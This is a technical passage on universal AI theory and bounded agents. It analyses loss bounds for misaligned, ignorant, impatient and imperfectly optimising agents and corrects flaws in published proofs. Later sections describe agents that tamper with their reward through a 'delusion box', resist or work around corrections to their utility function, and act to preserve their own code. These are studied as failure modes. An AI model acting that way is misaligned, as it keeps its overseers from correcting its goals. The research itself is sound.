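An agent's beliefs about whole universes affect how it treats other agents like itself. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent gives probability $\alpha$ to universes in which the other player is an exact copy that makes the same choice. In the rest, the other player cooperates half the time. Suppose also that both kinds of universe make the agent's own choice equally likely, so that the choice does not change $\alpha$. Cooperation has an expected payoff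 of $0.6\alpha + 0.3(1-\alpha)$, and defection has an expected payoff of $0.2\alpha + 0.6(1-\alpha)$. The agent therefore cooperates if $\alpha$ exceeds 3/7. An agent that takes the other player's choice to be independent of its own always defects.

The universal prior gives extra weight to such copies. A universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents, since the agent's program has to appear only once. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

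Whether a rational agent should cooperate for this reason is disputed. The agent's choice is evidence about the copy's choice but does not cause it, and the same kind of reasoning led joint AIXI to pull the left lever because doing so would be good news. The paper gives two reasons for adopting evidential decision theory: it opens new ways to cooperate, and it fits present-day predictive models, which estimate conditional probabilities. These are reasons to want such an agent or to expect it to be easy to build, and a defender of causal decision theory could accept both. The difference in behaviour also disappears in the general setting, because a dualistic agent can reach the same cooperation if it believes that the environment copies its move. That belief is false when the other player is a separate agent, and the paper argues that giving it much weight is harder to justify.

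The paper extends reflective oracles to whole universes so that agents' hypotheses can include the agents themselves. It also constructs an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which is a universal mixture over programs that can query the mixture's own predictions. The inductor stays closer to Solomonoff's original predictor because it does not reassign the missing probability of programs that never stop. But all agents that use it must have the same prior, and they can query it only a limited number of times per action, so they cannot plan over an infinite future. Agents with reflective oracles can plan over an infinite future and have different priors.

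None of this protects the agents from a bad prior. The paper proves that for any environment with several agents and any deterministic policies, the agents can hold beliefs that make each policy a best response and that nothing they observe contradicts. One example is the belief, built into the dogmatic prior, that deviating from a given policy will be punished. The paper suggests adapting Thompson sampling to embedded agents as a remedy but leaves this to future work.

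## How is an agent with inaccurate knowledge compared with an ideal one?

Tětek and colleagues assume that besides the agent's own knowledge $\kappa = (u, \rho, \gamma)$ there is a correct triple $\kappa^* = (u^*, \rho^*, \gamma^*)$. The function $u^*$ scores histories as the designers would want, $\rho^*$ gives the true probabilities of the percepts, and $\gamma^*$ gives the future the weight it should have. The ideal agent knows $\kappa^*$ and optimises perfectly. If another agent follows the policy $\pi$, its loss after a history $h$ is

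$$L(h) = V^*_{\kappa^*}(h) - V^{\pi}_{\kappa^*}(h).$$

The ideal agent therefore corresponds to the informed agent AIμ, not to AIXI. Measured against $\kappa^*$, AIXI has an inaccurate belief, and its ignorance counts as a fault.

The examples below use $\gamma = 0.99$ unless stated otherwise. The attainable value is then 100, so a loss of 1 is 1% of it.

### Four kinds of limited agent

An ε-misaligned agent has a utility function whose largest error is ε:

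$$\sup_{h} |u(h) - u^*(h)| = \varepsilon.$$

If a cleaning robot gives a tidy room a score of 0.70 when the correct score is 0.72, and no other score is further off, it is 0.02-misaligned. The definition covers every history, however rare, so a single history scored 0 instead of 1 makes ε equal to 1.

An ε-ignorant agent has an inaccurate belief, but after every history and action, the probability it gives to any set of next percepts is within ε of the correct probability. The largest such difference is the total variation distance between the two distributions. For example, a robot that expects rain with probability 0.62 when the correct probability is 0.60 is off by 0.02. Tětek and colleagues also define a relative error, which is at most ε when the ratio of the two probabilities lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$. If an agent gives a breakdown a probability of 1 in 2,000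 when the correct probability is 1 in 1,000, its absolute error is only 0.0005, but its relative error is 1.

AIXI has no small ε of this kind. Suppose the true environment is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. After a thousand tails in a row, which is extremely unlikely but possible, AIXI would be almost certain of another tail, while the correct probability would still be 0.1. Its error there is about 0.9, even if it predicts very well after typical histories.

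An impatient agent has a discount factor $\gamma$ below the correct $\gamma^*$. Tětek and colleagues expect real agents to plan over too short a time rather than too long, so they leave out agents that are too patient.

Misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents are all bounded-knowledge agents, which choose perfectly by their own lights. A bounded-optimisation agent may choose imperfectly as well. It is an ε-optimizer after the history $h$ if its action is worth at most ε less than the best one:

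$$Q(h\,\pi(h)) \;\geq\; \sup_a Q(ha) - \varepsilon.$$

As for the realistic agent, $Q(ha)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after $h$, including the effects of any policy the action installs.

### Why a misjudgement of ε costs at most 2ε

Tětek and colleagues bound the loss of a bounded-knowledge agent in terms of how badly it can misjudge the value of a policy. Suppose that for every policy and history, the value under the agent's $\kappa$ is within ε of the value under $\kappa^*$. Their central lemma is that the agent then loses at most 2ε.

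Let $\hat\pi$ be the agent's policy, which is the best one under $\kappa$, and let $\pi^*$ be the best policy under $\kappa^*$. After any history,

$$V^{\pi^*}_{\kappa^*} - \varepsilon \;\leq\; V^{\pi^*}_{\kappa} \;\leq\; V^{\hat\pi}_{\kappa} \;\leq\; V^{\hat\pi}_{\kappa^*} + \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality holds because the agent underrates $\pi^*$ by at most ε, the second because it prefers $\hat\pi$ to $\pi^*$, and the third because it overrates $\hat\pi$ by at most ε. Together, they imply that $\hat\pi$ is worth at most 2ε less than $\pi^*$.

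For example, suppose the best policy is worth 60 and another is worth 58.1. An agent that misjudges values by up to 1 may estimate them at 59 and 59.1, so it chooses the second policy and loses 1.9. The factor of 2 is necessary because the agent may underrate the best policy and overrate a worse one at the same time.

The proof uses the accuracy of two value estimates, one for the policy the agent follows and one for the policy it ought to follow. AIXI eventually learns the value of the policy it follows, but this isn't enough, because an agent with the dogmatic prior can estimate that value correctly and still greatly underrate the policy it ought to follow.

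The lemma also holds for agents that can modify themselves. A perfect optimiser installs only successors that are optimal by its own $\kappa$ on the histories that occur, so the lemma applies at step 10,000 as it does at step 1. If the agent's utility function or belief is inaccurate, the amount by which it can misjudge any policy has a bound that depends on ε and $\gamma$ but not on the step. For impatience, Tětek and colleagues calculate the worst loss directly, and it doesn't depend on the step either. They therefore claim that the performance of bounded-knowledge agents does not deteriorate over time.

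### Exponential deterioration

For ε-optimizers they reach the opposite conclusion. Consider a self-modifying agent that is an ε-optimizer at the start, after the empty history. On average, its loss at step $t$ compared with its initial policy is at most

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Because of discounting, a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The agent's loss measured from step 1 is at most $\varepsilon$, so $\gamma^{t-1}\delta \leq \varepsilon$, and dividing by $\gamma^{t-1}$ gives the first term of the bound. The second term is the attainable value, which no loss can exceed.

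Tětek and colleagues do not discount the loss at step $t$ back to the start, because they want to know how the agent performs from the perspective of people who live at step $t$ and share the original utility function. For those people, a unit of utility at that step counts in full.

They also construct an agent that comes close to the bound. There is only one possible percept, and the agent chooses between action 1, which gives utility 1, and action 0, which gives utility 0. Each policy in the sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ installs the next. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the first 459 policies choose action 1 and all later ones choose action 0.

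| Step | Upper bound on the loss | Loss of this agent | The same loss as counted at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0.99 |
| 201 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 0.99 |
| 301 | 20.4 | 20.2 | 0.99 |
| 401 | 55.7 | 55.3 | 0.99 |
| 460 | 100 | 100 | 0.99 |

From step 460 on, the guarantee allows the agent to lose everything. Yet discounted to step 1, the agent's loss is never more than 0.99, because $0.99^{459} \times 100 \approx 0.99$. Its initial choice therefore satisfies the definition of a 1-optimizer. Tětek and colleagues concede that the deterioration doesn't matter if we care only about discounted utility. It becomes serious if the designers care about the long run and introduced discounting for a practical reason, such as making the calculation feasible.

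The agent said to undergo "exponential deterioration" behaves perfectly for 459 steps and then fails completely at step 460. Its loss grows before then only because the failure is getting closer, so someone watching its actions would see no gradual decline.

A smaller ε delays the failure but does not prevent it. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the guarantee becomes empty at step 918, only 458 steps later than with an ε a hundred times larger. Stronger discounting makes the failure come earlier. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an ε of 1% of the attainable value, it can come at step 45. In slides for a 2021 workshop, Tětek and colleagues call exponential discounting "the culprit". The proof supports this, because the same argument limits the average loss to ε at every step when the lifetime is finite and there is no discounting, a case they leave to future work.

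### Does the earlier theorem hold only almost surely?

The bound for ε-optimizers applies to the average loss, and in a single history the agent may lose far more. Suppose the first percept is an alarm with probability 0.01. The agent installs a policy that plays perfectly if there is no alarm and gets nothing from step 2 on if there is one. The alarm costs 99 as seen from step 1, so the expected loss is 0.99 and the agent is a 1-optimizer. But in one case out of a hundred it loses the full 100 at step 2. (Tětek and colleagues give an example of this kind, but in their text the bad behaviour follows the common percept instead of the rare one. This must be a slip, since such an agent would lose nearly everything on average.)

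Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ recovers the main theorem of *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, that a perfect optimiser's later policies do as well as its first. Tětek and colleagues write that this theorem holds only almost surely (with probability 1), and that counterexamples to a stronger version with no exceptions are easy to find.

The assumptions in both papers rule out such counterexamples. The agent's belief gives each of the finitely many percepts a positive probability, so no sequence of percepts up to step $t$ has a probability of zero. A statement that holds with probability 1 therefore holds for every sequence.

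An exception requires a percept to which the agent gives a probability of exactly zero. The agent can then install a policy that behaves disastrously after this percept without expecting any loss, but it will suffer one if the percept occurs. So the objection doesn't apply to the theorem as stated, but it shows how much the theorem depends on the agent ruling nothing out.

### Does self-modification cause the deterioration?

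A policy that never modifies itself can behave exactly like the sequence $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ by choosing action 1 in the first 459 steps and action 0 from then on. Like the sequence, it starts as a 1-optimizer and loses 100 at step 460. Tětek and colleagues nevertheless claim that without self-modification an agent's optimisation error stays at most ε at every later step. In their proof, they say only that the guarantee stays the same, which is false for this policy.

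The problem is requiring ε-optimality only at the start. Leike noted in his thesis that a policy may be ε-optimal at first but not at later steps, and his definition requires ε-optimality after every history. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the traditional definition as applying to every state.

Economists had already drawn the same distinction in game theory. In *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) measure what a player could gain by changing strategy in two ways, discounted to the start of the game and at the moment of the change. One of their examples has a single player with a fixed strategy and no way to modify herself. She can continue for a payoff of 0 or end the game for a payoff of −1. With a discount factor of 0.99, if she continues for 459 periods and then ends the game, she loses less than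 0.01 when the loss is discounted to the start, but 1 when it is measured at the moment she ends the game.

The weaker definition can still be useful. Roy Radner used it in 1980 to explain how firms in an oligopoly might cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, strict rationality leads to defection in every round. But if both players cooperate until somebody defects, the best deviation is to defect in the last round, and in a long enough game the gain is negligible as seen from the beginning. Such a player cares about discounted payoffs from the first round, so it makes sense to judge her mistakes in the same way, but it doesn't make sense for an agent that should still work well at step 460.

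By definition, a fixed policy that is ε-optimal at every history never loses more than ε. For a self-modifying agent, the effect of requiring ε-optimality at every history depends on what has to be ε-optimal.

If the requirement applies to whatever policy is in control at each step, self-modification does no harm either. The value $Q$ takes the installed successor into account, so the agent's loss is at most ε at every step. An agent that searches afresh before each action comes close to this. If each action is at most 0.01 worse than the best one, assuming perfect play afterwards, and the agent keeps choosing in this way, its total loss is never more than $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$. (The small losses add up over the steps, which is why the error per step has to be a hundredth of the permitted total.)

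The requirement may instead apply only to the initial policy, as when engineers test a program in every situation before they release it. Self-modification then makes a difference. In the sequence above, the initial policy $\pi_1$ is a 1-optimizer after every history, because wherever we put it in control it starts another run of 459 good actions. If it could not modify itself, it would choose action 1 forever and lose nothing. With self-modification, it hands over control after one step, and nobody has tested its successors. The agent's performance therefore depends on whether the guarantee also holds for its successors. Tětek and colleagues come close to this point when they note that an agent's ε-optimality depends on the behaviour of its future versions.

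The contrast between knowledge and optimisation is also partly due to the definitions. A misaligned or ignorant agent has to be nearly right after every history, while the ε-optimizer has to be nearly right only at the start. Suppose we relax the requirement on knowledge in the same way and consider an agent whose utility function is correct for 459 steps and then reversed, so that it rewards action 0. As seen from step 1, the agent misjudges every policy by at most 0.99. It still loses 100 at step 460, even though it optimises perfectly. The definition of an ε-misaligned agent excludes this case because the agent's error under that definition would be 1, the largest possible.

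If we instead require both kinds of agent to be nearly right at every history, the difference almost disappears. Mailath and colleagues prove that if a strategy is optimal at every point in a game with nearly the same payoffs, it is nearly optimal at every point in the original game, and that the converse holds for strategies without randomisation. With one player, we can prove the converse by adjusting the scores. If a policy is ε-optimal after every history, any action that would have been better than the policy's own choice is better by at most ε. Lowering each such action's score by the difference makes the policy perfectly optimal for the new scores, and no score changes by more than ε. Some scores may fall slightly below 0, which their games allow. An observer therefore couldn't tell from the agent's behaviour whether it optimises a correct goal slightly badly or a slightly wrong goal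 perfectly.

### The combined bound

A real agent is likely to have all four faults at once. Tětek and colleagues give a bound for an agent that is an $\varepsilon_o$-optimizer at the start and has errors of $\varepsilon_u$ in its utility function and $\varepsilon_\rho$ in its belief, as well as a discount factor $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma^*$. If it can modify itself, its expected loss at step $t$ is supposed to be at most

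$$\min\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon_o}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) + f_{\text{util}}(\varepsilon_u, \gamma) + f_{\text{bel}}(\varepsilon_\rho, \gamma) + f_{\text{disc}}(\gamma, \gamma^*),$$

where the last three terms are the bounds for each knowledge error on its own. For a perfect optimiser, with $\varepsilon_o = 0$, they claim this bound almost surely and not merely on average.

The proof goes from the ideal agent to the limited one in four steps. It starts with the correct triple, then introduces the wrong discount factor, the wrong utility function, the wrong belief and finally the imperfect optimisation. If the losses at the four steps all used the same scale, the total loss would be at most their sum. But the loss from impatience uses the correct $\gamma^*$, while the other three use the agent's own $\gamma$, which makes distant losses look smaller than they are.

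The difference can be large enough to break the bound. Let $\gamma^* = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, and let the agent choose once between two options. Option A has a correct utility of 1 for the first five steps and 0 afterwards, and option B has 0 for the first five steps and 1 afterwards. Correctly discounted, A is worth 4.9 and B is worth 95.1. The agent's utility function is off by 0.45 in each later step, giving 0.45 under A and 0.55 under B. With its own discount factor, the agent values A at 25.1 and B at 24.9. It therefore chooses A and loses 90.2, which is more than the 86.7 allowed by the combined bound (45 from the utility function and 41.7 from impatience).

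Tětek and colleagues note that changing the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the guarantee. In this example, the improvement is not real. With the correct discount factor, the bound for the same utility error is 90. The formula seems to give an impatient agent a better bound, but that agent can lose more than 90.

The mistake is easy to repair. Suppose the other three errors together leave the agent within $\eta$ of the best value under $\gamma$. The method that Tětek and colleagues use for impatience then shows that the loss under $\gamma^*$ is at most

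$$f_{\text{disc}}(\gamma, \gamma^*) + \left(\frac{\gamma^*}{\gamma}\right)^{k-1}\eta, \qquad k = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\log_2 (1/\gamma)} \right\rceil.$$

Since $\gamma^{k-1}$ is greater than 1/2, the factor in front of $\eta$ is always below 2 (it is 1.41 in the example), so doubling the other three terms is enough. If the utility error were 0.01 instead of 0.45, the bound would rise only from 42.7 to 43.1, so for small errors the original formula is nearly right.

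Another problem is that the bound on the optimisation error is an average over histories weighted by the agent's probabilities, while the combined bound is an average weighted by the true ones. If the agent wrongly considers a percept very improbable, careless behaviour after it barely lowers the reward the agent expects, but may lower the true expected reward much more.

Suppose an agent chooses action 1 until an alarm sounds and action 0 forever after. It believes that the chance of an alarm is 1 in 100 million per step, while the true chance is about 1 in 10,000. Its belief is off by only 0.0001, and by its own estimate its careless reaction costs less than 0.0001. With $\gamma = \gamma^* = 0.99$, the combined bound at step 400 is about 2.0. But by then the alarm has sounded with a probability of 3.9%, and the expected loss is about 4.9. To be safe, one would have to add a term for the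 difference between expected and real histories, which can be as large as

$$\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon_\rho)^{t-1}}{1-\gamma}.$$

This term grows with $t$, so inaccurate beliefs can add to the deterioration if the agent also optimises imperfectly. A perfect optimiser avoids the problem, because it would not plan a careless reaction to any percept it considers possible.

### Later work

These bounds seem to have had little influence so far. Das (2022) summarises them in a few sentences in *Rationality in current era*, a survey of research on bounded rationality. He lists all four faults and reports that self-modification can reduce performance exponentially, without mentioning that Tětek and colleagues claim this only for imperfect optimisation.

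Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, use learning theory instead to study self-modification. Their learner classifies examples and changes itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately increases its utility on the limited data it has. They ask whether, given enough random examples from any source, its error will still probably come close to the lowest error possible with its methods.

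In an example from Wang and colleagues, the learner separates points on a line with a polynomial and may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this increases the learner's utility. A polynomial of degree $d$ can reproduce any labelling of $d+1$ points, including a random one. If only a better fit counts, each increase may look like an improvement, while the learner becomes less able to distinguish a pattern from noise. Wang and colleagues prove that the ability to learn survives self-modification if and only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity of all the rules the learner could come to use. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a certain margin and keeps complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data.

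Wang and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the claim that bounded-knowledge agents stay as good as they were, because that claim assumes an error of at most ε after every history. In Tětek and colleagues' model, a modification changes the agent's actions but not the accuracy of its beliefs. Wang and colleagues' learner can change how it forms its beliefs, so an error bound that held at the start isn't guaranteed to hold later.

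## What does an inaccurate utility function cost?

Suppose an agent has the correct belief and discount factor, but its utility function is off by up to ε after every history. At each future step it misjudges the score of a policy by at most ε, so it misjudges the policy's whole value by at most

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A perfect optimiser loses at most twice the amount by which it can misjudge a policy, so the loss is at most

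$$f_{\text{util}}(\varepsilon, \gamma) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent misjudges values by up to 1 and loses at most 2 out of the attainable 100. The bound on the loss is $2\varepsilon$ times the attainable value for every discount factor.

Tětek and colleagues show with an example that no smaller bound would hold. There are two actions and only one possible percept. Action 1 has a correct utility of 1 and action 0 has $1-2\varepsilon$, but the agent gives both a score of $1-\varepsilon$. It may therefore take action 0 forever and lose $2\varepsilon$ at every step, which adds up to the full bound. This example requires the agent to break the tie in favor of the worse action, but slightly different numbers remove the tie. Suppose the correct utilities of actions 1 and 0 are 1 and 0.981, and the agent scores them 0.99 and 0.991. Neither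 score is off by more than 0.01, yet the agent strictly prefers the worse action and loses 1.9 in total.

Errors in practice might be random instead of always pointing the wrong way. Tětek and colleagues consider an agent whose score for each history is ε too high or ε too low with equal probability, except that scores stay between 0 and 1. In their two-action example, the two scores are then equal with probability 1/4. If the agent takes the worse action whenever this happens, it loses $\varepsilon/2$ per step on average and $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$ in total. That is 0.5 in the numerical case, a quarter of the worst case. (The calculation is rough, because it ignores the random errors further ahead, which a perfect optimiser would also take into account.)

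Random errors add up in this way because the agent chooses again at every step and tends to pick whatever it overrates. If it chose only once, between two fixed sequences of actions, most of the errors would cancel, and it would typically misjudge each sequence by about 0.07 instead of 1.

### When there is little to gain

A loss of at most 2 out of 100 can still be everything the agent could have gained. Suppose a robot needs 100 steps on the road to deliver a parcel. The correct utility function gives 1 for each delivery and 0 for everything else, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a robot that keeps delivering parcels achieves a value of 0.58. The robot's own function also gives 0.01 for every step it spends on its charger. Staying there forever is worth 1 by this function, so the robot never delivers anything. It loses the entire 0.58, which is still well within the bound.

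*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of mistake, in which a proxy (a stand-in for the correct reward) also rewards a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. In its main example, an agent that stays at this intermediate state collects on average a twentieth of the proxy reward for the final goal. It would average less by pursuing the final goal, because after each success it must go a long time without reward. Tětek and colleagues allow for such cases when they suggest comparing a loss with what is attainable in the particular situation, as well as with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

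### The delusion box

AIXI's goal is its reward signal, which may be accurate in ordinary histories but completely wrong once the agent controls the signal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model this with a delusion box, a device between the world and the agent's sensors that can change what the agent observes. Part of each action is a program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but an agent that maximises reward can program it to show a reward of 1 forever.

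Let $P$ be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. On a scale from 0 to 1, using the box is worth at least $P$. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, even if the agent would get the maximum reward in every world without a box. It follows that the agent uses the box once

$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work brings 0.6 per step, a probability of 0.72 is enough.

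With $\gamma = 0.99$, this agent expects 100 from the box and 60 from honest work. If the correct score while the box is on is 0, it loses 60. Its belief may be perfectly accurate, since it expects to see a reward of 1 and does. But its utility function, which was correct until the agent used the box, is now off by 1. The bound is therefore uninformative, because with $\varepsilon = 1$ it is 200, twice the attainable value.

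The box also makes it harder to assume that a correct utility function can score histories. If the box replaces every observation, a tidy house and a burning one may produce the same history. One can still define $u^*$ as the average of the true scores over all the situations that could have produced a history. But that average depends on the environment, so designers would have to know the environment before they could write the function.

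Replacing the reward with a goal doesn't solve the problem if the goal refers only to observations. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that wants to see a certain sequence of observations, and whose utility halves with each step of delay. If seeing the sequence takes 20 steps without the box and 10 with it, the agent uses the box once it thinks the probability that the box exists is above $2^{-10}$, or about 1 in 1,000. An agent that wants to predict its observations programs the box to make them predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau acknowledge that most of these arguments are informal.

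### Corrupted rewards

An agent can also receive false rewards without trying to control the reward signal. In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) describe such cases with two reward functions, a true one and an observed one. In some states a corruption function changes the true reward before the agent sees it.

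Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the two rewards never differ by more than some ε, which is the premise of the bound above. They rejected this assumption because all their introductory examples violate it. Instead, they limited the number of corrupt states and allowed the error in each to be as large as possible.

The difference is easiest to see in a small case based on their proof. A robot can stay in any of 100 rooms, whose observed rewards are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. Two rooms are corrupt. The one that shows 1 really gives 0.01, and vice versa. The error averages only about 0.02 over the rooms, but the robot goes to the room that shows 1 and loses 0.99 per step forever. If the error were 0.02 in every room, the robot would lose at most 0.04 per step.

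Everitt and colleagues prove that, under nearly every prior, an agent can do just as badly even if it knows about corruption and treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true one. The agent sees a room's reward only while it is in that room, so nothing it observes elsewhere can contradict a false reward. It may therefore settle in a corrupt room that looks good under its prior.

Without any limit on corruption, no agent can do well in every case. For every true reward function $\dot R$ there is a reversed one, $1 - \dot R$, and corruption can make the observed rewards the same for both. Whatever the agent does, it does badly under one of them. By the theorem, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest possible.

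A partial remedy is to optimise less hard. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the options that look best. If the robot picks from the ten rooms with the highest observed rewards, it enters the corrupt one with probability 1/10 and gets 0.86 per step on average. This works only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, and it lowers the robot's reward somewhat when nothing is corrupt.

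### Proxies that leave something out

Designers may also give an agent a goal that omits something they value. In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell modelled human value as a function of several attributes and found conditions under which omitting any one of them always leads to catastrophe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues ask what happens when the agent's goal includes every attribute but weights them incorrectly.

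Suppose a restaurant can divide one unit of effort between customer satisfaction $s$ and meals served $m$. Its owners value $2s + m$, but the agent that runs it maximises $s + 2m$. The agent puts all the effort into meals, so the owners get 1 instead of the 2 they would get if it all went into satisfaction. Cross and colleagues prove a general version for cases where the attributes have limits. Suppose people value an outcome at only η, and no attribute in it can increase without another decreasing. Then some proxy that increases with every attribute leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to that outcome, or to one people value no more highly.

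Cross and colleagues also study proxies that agree with the correct function almost everywhere. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last makes two trains crash. The agent's function differs only in scoring the crash at 1, so a powerful optimiser causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a single wrong score could still be enough to cause a crash. For continuous worlds, they prove that for any limit on the share of the world the proxy gets wrong, however small, some proxy within that limit leads to the worst outcome. This proxy has a narrow peak exactly where the correct function is lowest.

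All of this is consistent with the bound, because the error at the peak is as large as it can be, but it shows why the premise is hard to check. Tests on a sample of situations can show that errors are rare, or small on average, but the bound depends on the largest error anywhere. In one method described in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), designers infer a proxy from a person's choices between pairs of outcome sequences of limited length. A finite set of such choices leaves most histories untested.

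Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. They regard the proxy with the narrow peak as unnatural, and expect that under a strict test the most natural proxies will be well aligned. Estimating the risk would require a probability for each proxy. Giving simpler functions higher probability seems reasonable, but each function's probability would then depend on the choice of universal machine, as it does in AIXI's prior.

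### Why a small error can be permanent

If people notice an error in an agent's utility function after 1,000 steps, they may want to correct it. According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, a realistic agent evaluates this change with its present function, so it resists any correction that would lower its utility by that function.

How strongly the agent resists correction depends on the error in its utility function. In the two-action example without the tie, the correction would make the agent switch from an action it scores at 0.991 to one it scores at 0.99. By its own estimate it would lose 0.1 in total, while the designers would gain 1.9. The agent therefore resists if it loses nothing by doing so. In general, exchanging the two utility functions in the proof of the bound shows that the policy that is best by the correct function is worth at most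 $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ less to the agent than its own best policy. An agent with an ε of 0.01 would therefore give up at most 2 out of 100 to avoid the correction, so it would not resist if doing so lost it more than that.

For the agent with the delusion box, the same correction would reduce the value from 100 to 60, so the agent would give up as much as 40 to prevent the correction. The agent whose error does the most harm therefore also has the most to lose from being corrected. Ring and Orseau describe a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program with one that always receives a reward of 0. An agent with a delusion box then gets the maximum reward for exactly as long as its program survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code.

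Even an agent that can't prevent a correction may work around it. A commenter on Anja Heinisch's post *Universal agents and utility functions* describes an agent that sends two letters, each A or B. Its present utility function gives 10 for AA, 1 for BB, 0 for BA and −1 for AB. After the first letter, a new function will take over that swaps the scores of AA and AB. If the agent sends A, its successor will add B, which scores −1 under the present function. An agent that foresees this sends B instead, and its successor adds another B, which scores 1 under both functions. If the new function is the correct one, the correction succeeds, but the designers get 1 when they could have had 10 for AB.

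Tětek and colleagues leave out any mechanism that would let people correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour. They describe such correction as far from solved and see their results as a reason to research it more.

### Utility functions over histories

A common proposal is to give AIXI a utility function in place of a reward. To explain why, Heinisch gives the example of an agent rewarded whenever a man called Bob presses a button. The agent can help Bob, but it can also threaten or deceive him, or get someone else to press the button. A utility function could refer to Bob's actual situation instead. Heinisch considers this safer but strictly harder, because designers would have to describe what they value in advance. A commenter objects that the agent would still have only sensory data to tell real success from apparent success.

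*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* responds by defining utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent that knows it has switched on a delusion box then gains no utility from the pleasant observations the box produces. This requires an accurate model, but the paper points out that an agent with a bad model will fail in much simpler ways. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, for example, may shoot himself. That is true, but a model good enough to recognise pistols may still be wrong about what people value.

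Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, work out the mathematics of an AIXI with a general utility function. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that a long enough initial part of a history determines the whole history's utility to any desired precision. Discounted rewards meet this condition, but it fails for the earlier example of the undiscounted button, which gives more reward the longer the agent waits.

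The agent also needs a way to score a history that some hypotheses predict only up to a point. Their programs stop producing percepts, which leaves some probability unassigned. If this missing probability is interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, designers have to assign a utility to each history that breaks off. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this interpretation and find it as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. Under that second interpretation, a program that stops has failed to make a prediction, and the agent considers every way of distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations.

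To choose an action under such ignorance, they use the Choquet integral. For a utility function $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\oint u \, d\nu = \int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\, db,$$

where $\nu(u \geq b)$ is the probability that utility reaches at least $b$. Missing probability counts towards a level $b$ only if every possible continuation reaches that level. The integral therefore equals the expected utility under the worst way of distributing what is missing. If the next reward is 1 with probability 4/6 and 0 with probability 1/6, and the other 1/6 is missing, the integral is 4/6. The most favourable distribution would give 5/6.

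When 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, and the integral equals AIXI's ordinary value. With other rewards, the two readings can lead to different choices. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky one that gives a reward of 2 but half the time ends the environment first. The rewards have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If missing probability means death, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, because no lower reward exists. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so an agent that assumes the worst about what it doesn't know takes the risk, while one that treats missing probability as death plays safe.

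The ignorance reading removes the preference for death that appears when all rewards lie between −1 and 0. The agent then assumes the worst continuation, −1 forever, so it no longer treats ending the environment as an escape. This reading also makes values slightly easier to compute, because if a program can approximate the utility function from below, one can also approximate the value from below. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that this doesn't directly make AIXI itself easier to approximate, and that ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst. Their definition gives designers far more choice of utility function but doesn't help them find the right one.

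### Learning what people value

Designers could instead leave the agent to work out what people value. Its utility function would stay fixed as "whatever people value", and the agent would treat what people say and do as evidence of what that is. A correction would then change the agent's beliefs but not its goal, so a realistic agent would have no reason to resist a correction it considers good evidence.

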